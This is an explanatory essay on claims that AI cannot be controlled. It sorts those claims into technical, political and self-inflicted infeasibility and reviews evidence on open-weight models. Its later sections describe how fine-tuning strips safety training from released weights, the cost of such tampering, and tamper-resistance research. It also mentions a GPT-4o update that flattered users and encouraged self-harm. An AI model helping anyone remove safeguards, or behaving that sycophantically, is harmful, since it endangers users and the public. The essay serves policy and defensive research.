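# Claims that AI controls cannot work: technical, political and self-inflicted infeasibility

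## What it means to say that AI cannot be controlled

Politicians, commentators and researchers often say that artificial intelligence cannot be controlled. In debates about policy they usually mean that nobody can stop dangerous AI from spreading: sooner or later, anyone who wants a system that can break into a power grid or help to make a virus will have one. Control in this sense means the limits that governments or companies set on who may build, obtain or use an AI system. Rules against exporting chips are controls, and so is a company's refusal to hand over its model. (Researchers also use "AI control" for ways of supervising a model whose behaviour they do not trust. That is a separate subject.)

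The sentence "AI cannot be controlled" can stand for three different claims. A senator might tell a hearing, "You can't ban mathematics. Once this stuff exists, it's on every laptop." He is claiming technical infeasibility, meaning that no available method could make the control work, whoever tried it. If he is right, a law against the spread of AI would be useless, and the money should go to protecting hospitals and power grids from attackers who will have AI anyway.

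A columnist might write, "We know how to stop this, but Washington will never cross the chip industry and Beijing will never sign." She is claiming political infeasibility, because she accepts that a workable control exists but predicts that governments will not adopt or enforce it. If she is right, better engineering won't help, and supporters of the control will have to persuade legislators and foreign governments. A bad accident or an election could prove her wrong within months.

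A former official might say instead, "We had this locked up until the companies put it on the internet for free." This is a claim of self-inflicted infeasibility, because it blames the control's failure on an avoidable decision by developers. If he is right, nobody can undo that decision, but people can still influence developers whose models have not yet been released.

### How a model is made and reaches its users

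Following a model from the factory to the user, starting with specialised chips, shows where a control could act. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published a comparison with nuclear technology: building and running an advanced model both require advanced chips, much as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Developers use thousands of these chips together. The computing power they use is called compute and is often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

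During training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The weights are the whole product of this long and expensive process, and they fit in files that anyone can copy. Whoever has them can run and alter the model without paying to train it again.

The developer then chooses how people will access the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send in questions through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). This is called a hosted or closed model, and the developer can shut a user out at any time. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. (Journalists often write "open-source", though strictly that would mean publishing the training data and code as well.) Many people use open-weight models without downloading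 them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist firms, can offer such a model to customers, and users with suitable hardware can run it themselves. If one host cuts off a customer, the customer can go to another.

The opposing camps agree that the release of model weights cannot be reversed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models and signed by more than two hundred companies and organisations, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, wrote in July 2026 that a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has released them.

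Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week, according to Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. Developers without the weights can still partly copy a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, which is called distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it takes much less compute than training from scratch.

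### Where a control could act

There are six points along this path at which a government or a company could step in.

1. Chip sales. A government can forbid the sale of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to certain buyers, and can try to keep track of chips after the sale. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories of chips and building in features that report a chip's location. Because chips also run finished models, a limit here affects more than training.

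2. Training runs. A government can demand a licence, a report or a safety test for any run above a certain amount of compute, or forbid such runs altogether. The European Union's AI Act uses compute as a marker of high risk, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, did the same. Centre for Future Generations warns that developers may reach similar capabilities with less compute over time, so regulators have to keep revising the line. Rules against distillation also belong here.

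3. Custody of the weights. Between training and release the weights sit on the developer's computers, where a spy or a disgruntled employee might take them. The developer can guard them, and a state can set security standards and audit the developer against them.

4. The release decision. The developer can publish, hold back, or release in stages, and a government can require tests first or prohibit publication. A US rule of January 2025, which the next administration dropped, put export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted published ones, an exemption that *The Open Weight Paradox* treats as the hole in the whole scheme. China may go the other way. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads Beijing's proposal for new export controls as a signal that it could stop the flow of Chinese open models if it wished.

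5. Access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening. It restored Fable 5 worldwide nineteen days after the order, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Shortly after the shutdown OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for its GPT-5.6, as Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* has it.

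6. Use. A company that runs a model for others can watch for malicious requests and refuse them. A legislature can punish the harmful act, make hosts liable for the models they offer, or bar firms from using certain models. Some controls at this point never touch the AI at all, such as rules that make DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, custody, access and the release decision can no longer serve as control points for that model. The other control points remain, with varying force. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A single control point can also be strong against one kind of person and useless against another. Amodei, for example, objects to banning American firms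 from using Chinese open-weight models because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

Whether a control can work depends on what it is meant to restrict. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, from a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the American power grid. Training a frontier model costs more every year, so only a few organisations can do it at any time and a regulator can hope to find them all. The first model to reach a fixed capability may be very expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly afterwards.

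Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, inspectors could manage by watching the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and they would catch a smaller share of offenders while intruding on more people. She thinks the computing power needed for a given AI task falls in a similar way, and that a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

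That is a rough judgement. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a common view that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to six months. This shorter interval covers only the time until somebody publishes a comparable model, which may still need a rack of expensive chips to run.

Toner calls chip export controls useless for stopping someone from running eight processors in a basement. She considers them much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build the clusters needed for frontier training, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. So even if nobody can keep a fixed level of AI capability from terrorists for twenty years, it doesn't follow that nobody can slow a rival state at the frontier for two.

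Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability to more people, firms and states. Many people use the word approvingly. The signers of the open letter, for example, want America to win "by diffusing" AI into factories, hospitals and farms. Nonproliferation is a policy of preventing or delaying the diffusion of a dangerous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term for keeping such capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, and they discuss rivalry between great powers separately, under deterrence.

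Delaying the spread of an AI capability is a very different goal from preventing it. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders some time to prepare. She favours this too, but opposes trying to restrict access indefinitely. Critics who say a control "failed" because the capability eventually spread may be judging it by a standard its supporters never set.

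The word nonproliferation and much of the argument come from nuclear policy. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that the nuclear effort required treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and attributes its partial success to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. People disagree about whether chips are a similar bottleneck. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear framework because they say it inflates expectations and distracts from sector-by-sector rules.

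### Who says it, and what they want

The dispute became heated in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this prompted the open letter, whose signers came to include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

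Supporters of open models, including the signers, argue against prohibiting release because it is irreversible. Attackers will have advanced AI, they say, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders, especially in biology, where designing a virus might take far less time than making and distributing a vaccine. Both sides have financial interests. Many signers sell the chips and cloud services on which open models run, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Some people have accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, though Amodei denies ever having asked for one. Some supporters of open models barely rely on infeasibility. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is the greater danger, an objection to a ban that would hold even if the ban worked perfectly.

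Opponents of regulation tend to target one specific control. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to abandon export controls, arguing that they miss their aims and do serious damage. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* says AI looks "less like uranium and more like malware", but it proposes controls at the point of use, through cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Its general claim about AI therefore amounts to a preference for one control point over another.

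To shift attention and money towards defence, advocates of societal resilience argue that controls will fail. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that export controls may slow competitors but "can't keep up" with something so easy to copy, and that the United States should therefore build defensive AI that spots attacks as they begin. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Arms Control Association) makes a similar argument, starting from models that run on local hardware, where no company can see what the user asks. Toner also belongs in this camp, but she is impatient with people who stop at "it wouldn't even work". She replies that if the danger is real, showing that one answer fails does not reduce it.

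Some of the people most worried about AI also make infeasibility claims, usually about one way of controlling it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race between states, and turn to deterrence and government controls instead. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong, danielms (2026) has given up on companies regulating themselves. He wants a law to stop frontier development, which he says does not require a ban on open weights, and he discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. Both arguments are political claims about what companies will do, made in support of another control.

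None of these motives makes a claim false, but they are a reason to ask each time which control the speaker means and what they would replace it with.

### The order of the assessment

The assessment starts with the wording, because a claim about what is possible needs different evidence from a claim about what governments will do. It then examines the technical claim in two parts, first what anyone can still control after a model is released, and then whether limits on chips and training can hold. Next it turns to governments and their will to act. For the self-inflicted claim, it examines particular decisions by Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developers, then estimates how far the same capabilities would have spread if those developers had kept their weights private.

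Past forecasts come next, starting with predictions that dozens of states would acquire nuclear weapons, followed by predictions about other technologies that people called unstoppable. These lead to the question of whether calling control hopeless discourages people who might have attempted it, and so helps make the claim true. A worked case then applies all of this to the question that started the quarrel of July 2026, whether the United States can restrict open-weight models.

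## Working out which claim is being made

Most people who call AI uncontrollable don't say which kind of claim they are making, and many make two or three at once. A reader can usually find out by asking which control the speaker has in mind, against whom and for how long; what would have to change for that control to work; whether "can't" means impossible or something weaker; and whether the meaning shifts partway through the argument. Political philosophers have worked on the same problem more generally, because people dismiss proposals from open borders to nuclear disarmament as infeasible and mean different things by it.

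### Which control, against whom, for how long

In *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith starts from the everyday idea that an outcome is feasible if somebody can bring it about. Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. The harvest is feasible if a fruit-pickers' union is nearby and available, but not if the only person around is one woman with a basket, however hard she works. A crowd of strangers with no way of making decisions together doesn't count as "somebody". So a claim about feasibility is incomplete until it names an agent and a period of time.

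The hypothetical senator who told a hearing that you can't ban mathematics didn't say which control he meant or what it was supposed to achieve. His remark about laptops is a strong point against a law meant to keep a fixed capability from every criminal permanently, but it has no bearing on a limit on chip sales meant to slow a rival state for two years.

It also matters who "we" refers to. "We can't stop this" might be about Congress, the Western allies or humanity as a whole, which has no procedure for making decisions. In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Southwood points out that even if every member of a group could do its part, the members may not be able to work together. That problem arises for any treaty between rivals but matters much less for an American licensing rule.

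### What would have to change

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, separate two tests. One is categorical and asks whether anything rules the outcome out altogether. They call such an obstacle a hard constraint, and the laws of logic and physics are the plainest cases. The other test is comparative. It deals with soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives, which lower the chance of success and can shift over the years. Lawford-Smith writes the comparative measure as

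SF(O) = P(O | maxA)

The feasibility of an outcome O is the probability of O, given that the agent takes the best action available to it. Because this definition assumes that the agent tries, it separates the question of whether a government will act from the question of whether acting would help. Pessimists tend to treat these as one question.

Suppose Congress has a 5 per cent chance of passing a law that, once passed, would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a dangerous model from criminal gangs for a year. The chance that the law will both pass and work is 4.5 per cent. If the law instead had a 90 per cent chance of passing and a 5 per cent chance of working, the overall chance would be the same. "That'll never work" is a fair summary in both cases, even though the obstacle is a lack of votes in the first and an ineffective method in the second.

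It therefore helps to ask what would have to change for the control to work. The claim is technical if the control needs an invention, and political if it needs a vote, a treaty or a budget for inspectors. If the control would have worked had a developer kept its model's weights private, the claim is one of self-inflicted infeasibility.

### Impossible, too costly, too late, imperfect

Speakers often say "can't" when they mean that a control would cost too much. Southwood argues that cost and feasibility are separate questions, because one can always grant that a proposal would be extremely costly and still ask whether it is feasible. The difference matters because people stop considering an option they think is infeasible, but they keep considering a costly one, since the alternatives may cost even more. Treating a costly control as impossible therefore rules it out before it has been compared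 with the alternatives.

"Too late" is normally true of some particular thing, such as a model whose weights are already public, so anyone making the claim needs to specify which model or capability they mean.

The most common mistake is to take "cannot be perfect" for "cannot work". Suppose ten groups want a dangerous model and a control stops seven of them. The remaining three may be too many if the fear is an engineered virus, but stopping seven would be a triumph if the aim is to reduce fraud. Whether the control failed therefore depends on what it was for. In *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), Gilabert gives a related warning against drawing a fixed line through a graded scale and calling everything below it infeasible, because the line hides differences between options that fall on the same side. A control that stops seven groups and one that stops two might both be said not to work,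 but the choice between them would still matter a great deal.

### Unwilling or unable

"Congress can't take on the chip industry" may be a claim about what Congress is unwilling to do, not what it is unable to do. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, David Estlund (2011) accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, but he denies that the same goes for what they merely won't do. In his example, Bill dumps his household rubbish by the road and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Estlund defines a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up, so Bill is able to take his rubbish to the dump.

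Legislators are often in a position like Bill's. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) describes an American senator who can make a bill for fairer healthcare more likely to pass just by voting for it. She may lose her seat as a result, but Silva treats that as a risk that doesn't make the vote any less feasible for her.

Other philosophers think Estlund relies on too easy an example. Gilabert says the trip to the dump is hard or unlikely for Bill, but not impossible. Gilabert argues that someone with a real phobia, who cannot decide to do something at all, can't do it intentionally, so in that case being unable to will it does mean being unable to do it. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* offers a rival account of feasibility that also counts the obstacles that stop people from trying.

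Estlund's side of the argument seems the better guide for governments. A legislature isn't much like a man with a phobia, because its members are replaced and an accident can change their votes. But Estlund also says that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. Unwillingness is therefore a good reason not to build this year's policy around a law that nobody will pass, but a poor reason to stop asking for the law. Southwood notes that mistaken ideas about feasibility can excuse political agents too easily.

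### Where the three kinds run together

Some technical barriers exist because nobody paid to remove them. Lawford-Smith allows that hard constraints can be temporary, such as the limits of a budget or a workforce. She can't speak Portuguese, for example, but she can take a class. Similarly, someone might object that nobody knows where all the advanced chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes approaches that could help to locate existing chips and bring them under monitoring. If no government has funded such work, the objection may be true today for a political reason. It therefore helps to ask how much anyone has spent on trying, because repeated failure by well-funded engineers is much better evidence of a technical barrier than a lack of attempts.

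One actor's choice can also constrain another. Lawford-Smith observes that it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Australia depends on his decision. On her account, an agent's own reluctance never makes an action less feasible for that agent, but other people's reluctance does. The earlier law, with a 5 per cent chance of passing and a 90 per cent chance of working if passed, therefore has a feasibility of 0.9 for Congress. A campaigner has to reckon with Congress, so if her best effort would raise the chance of passage to 20 per cent, the law's feasibility for her is 0.18.

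How much control anyone has over a Chinese company's decision to publish a model likewise depends on who is acting. The company can choose not to publish, Beijing could forbid publication, and Washington can only try to influence the decision. The philosopher David Wiens objects that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false because money and institutions are finite too. Silva similarly replies that resources belong to particular agents, so one agent's limit may not limit another.

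The three-way split still works for sorting individual reasons, each tied to a control, an actor and a date, but not for sorting whole speeches, let alone the people who make them. Even a single published model can belong under two headings. "Nobody can get it back" is a technical claim, and "they needn't have released it" is a claim about an avoidable decision.

### Two predictions about what people will do

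The LessWrong post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* is easy to classify because its title contains the word "won't". It argues that anyone can grasp what a nuclear bomb does to a city, while the danger from AI far cleverer than people is abstract and easy to caricature. It adds that companies never sold warheads for profit, whereas the same AI that might be dangerous writes code and helps to discover drugs. Both reasons are political, since they concern what voters and governments will accept. An accident that made the danger plain would weaken the case, but new monitoring technology would not affect the point about public understanding.

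The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. In its account, American law would make the United States comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that China did not. It cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour in the Cold War as precedents. This is a political claim about a rival's intentions, but it also depends on whether violations can be detected, which is a technical question. Cheating benefits China only if it goes unnoticed or unpunished. If inspectors could reliably find large clusters of chips, Beijing's intentions would matter less, and the argument would also have to assume that nobody would respond to a violation.

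### Narayanan and Kapoor: mostly a claim about cost

In May 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against "extraordinary" government intervention in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had written that AI's dangers might compel governments to stop companies from selling certain products. They define an intervention as more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. These criteria concern a control's burdens and legitimacy, so a control could be extraordinary in all three respects and still work.

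They then turn to whether it would work. They write that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, that the core techniques are well known, and that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. These are technical claims, and the first depends on whether chips can serve as a bottleneck. When they add that any nonproliferation regime would face "constant erosion", they imply that it would work imperfectly rather than not at all.

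Narayanan and Kapoor's key figure is the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities, which they put at a few months at most. They attribute it to open-weight models and widespread API access, both of which developers chose to provide. The figure therefore describes the gap under present policy, not how long it would be if governments or developers closed those two routes. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, saying that truly enforcing nonproliferation would mean restricting open-weight models and even API access, with a licensing regime behind it. They object to this as a slippery slope, not as impossible, and ask whether supporters would also want approval for every release, or limits on researchers moving between countries. Since other dual-use technologies will follow AI, they expect government power to expand permanently.

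Their historical example fits the same reading. The US government once put export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. They say court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back. They present this as a lesson about liberty, and a control that courts strike down ends differently from one that criminals get round.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider nonproliferation politically tractable, because the president could impose it alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act. They do not claim that governments would refuse to act. In their account, the political obstacles face the policy they prefer, resilience, which means helping schools, hospitals and power grids withstand attacks. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they concede that Washington is bad at all of these.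 They urge it to try anyway, which is roughly the advice Estlund would give Bill.

They argue that the drawbacks of strict control would outweigh the benefit of a few months' delay. They support milder steps, such as testing models before release so that defenders have more time. To answer them, a critic would have to show that strict control has smaller drawbacks than they think or would cause a longer delay. They do once write that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably" become widely available. Toner's point about falling costs supports that in the long run, but leaves open whether a stricter policy could extend the delay from a few months to two years.

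### The Free Beacon: one conclusion, several claims

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* considers several controls, including a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, proposed by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. It concludes that all of them "will not work", but the kind of reason it gives changes almost from sentence to sentence.

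| What the writer argues | Kind of claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Four more states have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT, on top of the original five | Imperfect, treated as failed | How many would have them without the treaty |
| American protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building bombs | None: a different control worked | Whether AI has any equivalent of a security guarantee |
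| Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight hacking program against Taiwan | Too late, for one capability | Whether stronger models are still unpublished |
| Washington cannot give the guarantees that such a treaty needs | Technical or political, depending on why | Whether victims can identify attackers, and whether governments would then retaliate |
| No sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools | Political | What states have given up before, and in return for what |
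| The bill would let other countries overtake American companies | Too costly | How fast rivals would catch up |

The first row is the clearest example of the error about perfection. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century looks like failure only if the goal was to have none. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara had thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, with many others to follow.

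The writer also switches between proposals. The writer concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work", which is a serious objection to the Sanders bill, because it would bind only the United States, but not to a treaty, whose purpose is for several sides to disarm together.

The writer also mentions a letter in which thousands of AI company employees asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier development. Those tools don't yet exist in usable form, and the NPT's record cannot show whether research would produce them.

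The remaining claim, the political one, is the strongest in the piece. A country under constant cyberattack has good reason to keep its best tools, and it can't count on anyone else to punish an attacker. But the writer also reports that within a single summer Donald Trump went from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of AI models, because of what they could do to cybersecurity. Restricting what companies may publish is a much smaller step than giving up one's own weapons, so this doesn't contradict the political claim. It does suggest that a forecast of what leaders will never do about AI can go out of date within months.

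## Checking what can still be controlled once a model is released

Both camps accept that nobody can recall published weights, and the Free Beacon's remark about Chinese hackers relies on this. People tend to conclude from it that no safeguard inside a published model can last and that nobody can limit who runs it. Either conclusion could be false even though weights can't be recalled, so each needs its own evidence.

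### What publication changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and take down the old one. That would keep some new users away from the faulty version, but everyone who already had a copy could still use and share it.

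A licence gives a developer little control over a released model. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* explains that the Apache 2.0 licence generally lets anyone use, modify and redistribute a model commercially if they keep the required notices. A stricter licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer then has to find the offender and sue in a court whose orders the offender will obey. That may work against a bank, but it did not stop the people who posted LLaMA's weights in 2023 in breach of its terms. Casper and colleagues think forensic tools now being developed, including statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, could help to enforce licences, but an investigator would still need access to the suspect model, which a criminal has no reason to give.

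Once a model's weights are published, users can also undo its safety training. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can change how the model behaves by training it further on a smaller set of data, which is called fine-tuning. Companies do this for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to their own documents, but *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that they can weaken its refusals without noticing. Other people remove the safeguards on purpose. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of model variants with every guardrail removed, and that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared.

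Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but they can download a version of the model that somebody more skilled has already altered. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic can detect and ban people who misuse its hosted model Claude, but people who run a model on their own machines can leave out the screening. Microsoft and NVIDIA signed the July letter defending open weights, yet they concede in joint guidance that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the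 weights, according to Help Net Security's summary, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

### What a user still needs

Copying a published model costs almost nothing, but running it can be expensive because the weights have to fit into the chips' memory. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, so the user needs at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more to serve many people at once. A model with seven billion weights of the same size needs about seven gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer. The term "open-weight model" covers both. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about four hundred times the size of others.

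The hypothetical senator's claim that "it's on every laptop" is therefore right about small models and wrong, for now, about the largest. Users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, though this usually makes it less capable, and Toner's argument about falling costs suggests that a small model will in time match today's large one. Hardware also limits how much people can use a model more than whether they can use it at all. A fraud ring that wants to hold ten thousand conversations at once needs a great many chips, but someone who wants a model to tutor them in virology can rent a rack of chips for a few days.

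People without such hardware can use a hosting company, which sees their requests, knows who is paying and can refuse them. The Manhattan Institute observes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the bare cost of computing, which leaves each host little reason to spend money on vetting customers or to turn any away. A government could impose the same duties on every host within its reach. *The Open Weight Paradox* lists some candidates, including liability for firms that deploy modified models, logs of training runs, and caps on computing power for unverified jobs. Such rules would cover a customer who rents chips from a law-abiding company, but not one who owns the chips or rents them in a country without the rules.

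Expertise is a weaker barrier to hostile fine-tuning than it may seem. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they say it is unclear how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training data. Even with a dangerous answer from a model, someone who wants to make a virus still needs materials and a laboratory, which is why Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of DNA orders.

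### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work when a user has the model's weights and intends harm. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the aim is to make removing safeguards take more resources than most attackers have.

The early attempts concentrated on refusal. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, in which the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model to withstand it. Inventors of such defences often report that they resist thousands of hostile training examples or more. The best result that outside testers have confirmed, according to Casper and colleagues, is several hundred training steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights and can cover several examples, so the gap is narrower than it looks.)

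Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test of how models respond to tampering. They subjected 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and method, they tried forty variations and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under the tampering method that worked best on it.

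TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the protected model scored about 18 per cent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against about 45 per cent for the unprotected one, and answers in the wrong format accounted for only eight points of the loss. The team also applied seven defences itself and found that none withstood a full-strength attack. Some helped against a much weaker attack, in the best case cutting the score from 0.56 to 0.07, so such defences may stop a careless or half-hearted attacker. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but results were no better in preliminary tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion.

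Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, and further training can bring it out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep it out of the weights. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), after removing documents related to biological weapons. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect terms, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. That review took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

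The team measured the effect with biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. They resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

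That is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It ran for about seventeen hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would have cost about a hundred dollars, assuming each chip rents for three dollars an hour. The experiment therefore shows that a filtered model can resist an attack a hobbyist could afford, but not how it would fare against a criminal organisation with a much larger budget.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered model made good use of a passage containing the answer when they supplied one. Adding a second type of defence blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They reply that someone who can find the documents could read them without the model. I would not rely on that reply too much, since a novice may get much more from a paper with a model to explain it. But a model that knows nothing about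 a subject may also be bad at searching for information on it, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues interpret the research as showing that it works for whole fields of science and engineering but poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data had no useful effect. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about hacking, and nobody yet knows whether a developer can remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need. This matters because cyberattacks are among the main reasons governments want to restrict models.

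Two studies from 2026 suggest that developers can do better than O'Brien's team did. Both use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and try to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. An attacker also needed up to thirteen times as much text to restore the medical ability after token filtering as after unlearning, a technique that tries to erase knowledge once training is over.

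Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training text, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every fifty ordinary training steps. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo the treatment, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it grew with size, which is encouraging. But 2.09 million tokens is still a small amount of text, roughly the length of fifteen or twenty novels and about 0.01 per cent of what the model had trained on. Nobody knows whether the trend continues up to models hundreds of times larger.

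Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond to further training at very different speeds. They argue that even if a model lacks dangerous information at release, that cannot by itself guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to add it. They retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that rewriting the weights in an equivalent form could shrink or even reverse the filtered model's advantage.

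The test was small, with three runs of 293 training steps each, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study. On questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 per cent, compared with 45 for the unaltered filtered model and 60 for the unfiltered one. The paper at one point calls the original resistance simply an artefact of how the weights were written, but later limits that conclusion to these runs, which is all the data support. Even the limited conclusion is enough to make a government wary of accepting "we filtered the training data" as proof that a model is safe to publish.

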